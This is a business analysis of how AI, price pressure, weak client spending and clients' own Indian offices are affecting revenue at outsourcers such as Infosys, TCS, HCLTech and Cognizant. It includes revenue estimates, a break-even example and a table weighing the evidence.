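The contract figures are harder to compare, because Infosys counts only large contracts and HCLTech only new ones, but they suggest that old work is shrinking. About $3.2 billion of Infosys's large contracts, or 62 per cent of their value, was new work rather than renewals. If those contracts run for five years, one quarter's signings will eventually add about 3 per cent to the firm's annual revenue. But Infosys expects to grow by only 1 to 2 per cent in the year to March 2027, partly because some of the new work hasn't started and probably also because it is earning less from its older contracts.

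### How far AI has lowered prices

Managers at several firms say that prices are under pressure. Jayesh Sanghrajka, Infosys's finance chief, attributes this pressure to competition and to clients' demands for higher productivity. Venu Lambu, who runs another Indian firm, LTM, says the prices rivals offer for large traditional contracts are becoming "a bit unmanageable". TCS, however, describes its own prices as broadly stable (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *TCS Q2 profit rises 8% YoY, AI revenue crosses $3 billion*), although its operating margin fell from 25.2 to 24 per cent over the year.

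Cognizant's chief executive, Ravi Kumar, says the industry's large deals of the past three years were mostly renewals, which clients signed early to take advantage of price competition. Long contracts therefore don't fully protect outsourcers from price cuts before the end date. A client with two years left on its contract can offer the supplier a longer one in return for a lower price now, and the supplier may accept for fear of losing the work later.

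None of these statements gives a percentage. A rough estimate is possible from the firms' AI revenue, because if AI revenue grows much faster than the total, revenue from everything else may be falling:

growth in other revenue = (1 + total growth) × (1 − AI share now) ÷ (1 − AI share before) − 1

AI's share of Infosys's revenue rose from 8.2 to 10.5 per cent in one quarter, according to Gandharv (2026), in *Infosys Q2 Earnings*. Total revenue grew 1.2 per cent, so non-AI revenue fell by about 1.3 per cent (1.012 × 0.895 ÷ 0.918 − 1).

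| Firm | AI share of revenue, June quarter | AI share of revenue, September quarter | Change in other revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | About 8.4% | About 10% | Down about 1% |
| Infosys | 8.2% | 10.5% | Down about 1.3% |
| HCLTech | About 4.6% | About 5.8% | Up about 1% |

At Infosys's rate, non-AI revenue would fall by about 5 per cent in a year. If a fifth of contracts came up for renewal each year and lower prices at renewal explained the whole fall, clients who renewed would be getting an average discount of about 25 per cent.

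The true price cut is probably smaller. An engineer who maintains a bank's software with AI may do much the same job as last year, but the firm can now count the work as AI revenue. The firms also define AI revenue differently. Yang (2026), in *Cognizant Earnings*, an analyst's note for Morningstar, estimates that Cognizant's AI services are growing two to three times as fast as the whole company, or perhaps 10 per cent a year. Infosys reports growth of 29 per cent in three months. The two firms sell similar services, so some of that gap must come from labelling. Infosys also says clients are buying less, which could explain part of the fall.

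Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, accepts that AI has lowered prices for traditional work but says it also helps outsourcers keep their margins. The weaker rupee could equally explain why margins have held up. Infosys earns most of its revenue abroad and pays most of its staff in India. If half its costs are in rupees, a fall of about 9 per cent in the currency should have added around three percentage points to its margin, yet the margin stayed at 21 per cent. Lower prices, higher wages and spending on AI could each have offset that gain.

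### The share sell-off of early 2026

At the end of January 2026 Anthropic released add-ons that adapted Cowork, its AI agent for office work, to particular jobs such as reviewing contracts and analysing accounts. Investors sold shares in software and IT services firms around the world. India's main index of IT shares fell by about 6 per cent on 4 February alone.

Somebody still has to fit an AI agent to each client's systems and procedures, and outsourcers already do that kind of work. The fear that agents would replace outsourcers was understandable, because these firms employ hundreds of thousands of people to do office work and anyone could now buy an agent for a small monthly fee.

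TCS's shares were 35.7 per cent lower on 8 October than at the start of the year, although its quarterly profit was 7.6 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore in FY27* (2026). Vasu says the sector's shares are recovering but are still down more than 30 to 40 per cent.

The firms' results since February suggest that the industry isn't losing its clients. HCLTech's new contracts were worth 27 per cent more than a year earlier, and it raised the bottom of its growth forecast from 1 to 2.5 per cent, according to Dhruvaraj's *HCLTech Q2 profit rises 21% YoY, narrows FY27 revenue guidance* (2026). TCS's revenue in the September quarter of 2025 was 3.3 per cent lower than a year before in constant currency, as Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat* reports, partly because a huge contract with an Indian state telecoms company was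 ending. TCS has since returned to growth, in a year when AI agents got much better.

Cognizant's results are less reassuring. The value of its new contracts rose 21 per cent in the first quarter, according to Cognizant (2026), then fell 6 per cent in the second and 7 per cent in the third. Contracts signed now bring in revenue over several years, so investors who expect a decline could still be right. Even so, a share price a third lower implies a future much worse than any of the results so far.

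### Weak client spending

Outsourcers mostly blame their slow growth on the economy. At Cognizant, Kumar points to higher oil prices, inflation and interest rates. He expects clients to buy more new AI systems, and says this should bring in more revenue than Cognizant gives up by sharing productivity gains with them. But clients have been slow to approve optional projects, and Cognizant has cut the top of its 2026 growth forecast from 6.5 to 4.4 per cent.

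Differences between industries give this explanation some support. Retailers suffer early when households spend less, and revenue from them fell by 7.7 per cent at Infosys, while TCS's revenue from consumer businesses fell by 1 per cent. Banks and insurers have at least as much paperwork and old software for AI to take over, but revenue from them grew at all five firms, by between 1.3 per cent at Wipro and 11.4 per cent at Cognizant. If AI were the main cause of slow growth, revenue from banks should be among the weakest.

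Technology companies adopted AI early and have the engineers to use it, so they are a more useful test of whether AI is replacing outsourcing. Infosys's revenue from them fell by 17.3 per cent, while TCS's revenue from a similar group of clients rose by 4.8 per cent. The fall at Infosys could be a sign of replacement, but the company may have just lost a few big projects, and Sanghrajka blames weak optional spending.

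Capgemini grew much faster than any of the five, by 11.7 per cent in constant currency, according to *Capgemini Q3 revenue rises 11.7% as AI demand drives second upgrade* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). A large part of that growth came from WNS, a back-office outsourcer that Capgemini bought in October 2025 for $3.3 billion, so the figure is weak evidence against blaming the economy for the five's slower growth. Capgemini evidently thought that processing other companies' invoices and claims would still be in demand, with AI agents doing more of the work.

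The economy can't explain everything, because weak spending alone gives a client no reason to ask for a share of AI savings. IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) describes a forecast that pricing pressure and disruption from AI will delay the industry's recovery until the financial year starting in April 2027.

### Clients' own offshore offices

A client can also get cheap foreign labour without an outsourcer by opening its own office in India, known in the industry as a global capability centre. Nasscom, India's IT trade association, counted more than 1,700 of these centres in the year to March 2024. They had about 1.9 million employees, more than TCS, Infosys and Cognizant now employ combined.

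Whether a company saves money by running its own offshore centre depends on the centre's size. Suppose an American retailer pays an outsourcer $45,000 a year for each engineer in India and could employ one directly for $30,000. Running its own centre costs another $4.5 million a year in managers, rent and recruitment. The centre needs 300 engineers to break even, and with 400 it saves the retailer $1.5 million a year.

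AI could reverse that calculation. If 200 engineers can do the work of 400, the retailer's own centre costs $1.5 million a year more than the outsourcer. But the retailer might still prefer to keep the centre, because a small team that knows its business can now do much more. AI could therefore shift work in either direction between outsourcers and clients' own offices, while reducing the number of people who do it.

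In October TCS announced that it was taking over the Indian centre of Best Buy, an American electronics retailer. One such transfer doesn't establish a trend, but it shows how the outsourcers' figures can mislead, because TCS gains revenue and staff although nobody has created any new work. TCS also says that clients are giving it work they used to divide among several suppliers, so some of its growth must come from work that its rivals have lost.

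Infosys's regional results are consistent with clients moving work in-house. American companies own most of the in-house centres in India, and Infosys's revenue fell by 1.5 per cent in North America but rose by 4.6 per cent in Europe. However, TCS's North American revenue grew, and the centres were spreading quickly before AI agents were much use. The centres explain well why outsourcers grow more slowly than they did ten years ago, but not why prices have come under more pressure recently.

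### Work that disappears and work that moves

An outsourcer's accounts can't show why a client is spending less. Suppose an insurer paid for 100 outsourced engineers last year and pays for 70 this year. AI may have taken over the work of the other 30, the insurer may have hired 30 engineers at its own office in Bangalore, or it may have postponed a project until interest rates fall. The outsourcer loses the same revenue in each case. To find out which happened, one would need to know how much work the insurer got done, how many people it employs in India and whether the project starts again.

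| Evidence | What it suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bristol Myers Squibb is ending contracts for monitoring cyber security because AI does the work | Work is disappearing | One client and no amounts |
| Companies in Project NANDA's study saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts | Work is disappearing, with the rest moving to clients' own staff | Anonymous cases, and no count of them |
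| Capability centres in India had 1.9 million staff by 2024 | Work is moving in-house | Some of it is work that outsourcers never did |
| Best Buy is handing its centre to TCS | Work is moving back to outsourcers | One case |
| Non-AI revenue is falling at Infosys and TCS | AI, lower prices or weak spending | Firms can relabel old work as AI |
| Wipro's revenue is flat and its workforce is shrinking | AI or ordinary cost-cutting | No breakdown of who left or why |
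| Outsourcers' total revenue is growing slowly | Any of the three explanations | Says nothing about where the work went |

The best evidence that outsourced work is disappearing therefore comes from individual clients, and the best evidence that it is moving in-house dates from before AI agents worked well. The industry's totals limit how large either effect can be. If AI had already removed a fifth of outsourced work, these five firms would have needed a huge amount of new business to keep their revenue and staff roughly level.

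Research using contract data has mostly looked at freelancers. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers for short jobs. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers in writing and other work exposed to AI got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month than those in less exposed work, and earned about 5 per cent less. Freelancers are easy to drop because they have no long contract and rarely have access to a client's systems, so the effect on outsourcers would probably have been slower. The study also measured the effects of the AI of 2022 and 2023, which could do far less than today's.

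A better test would follow the same clients' spending on AI and on outsourcing over several years. The British spending data came close but didn't link the two at individual businesses. Belgium's tax records, which Bijnens and colleagues used to study strategy projects, list each company's payments to its Belgian suppliers. Researchers would have to add import records, because an American AI developer, an Indian outsourcer and a client's own office in Bangalore are all outside Belgium.
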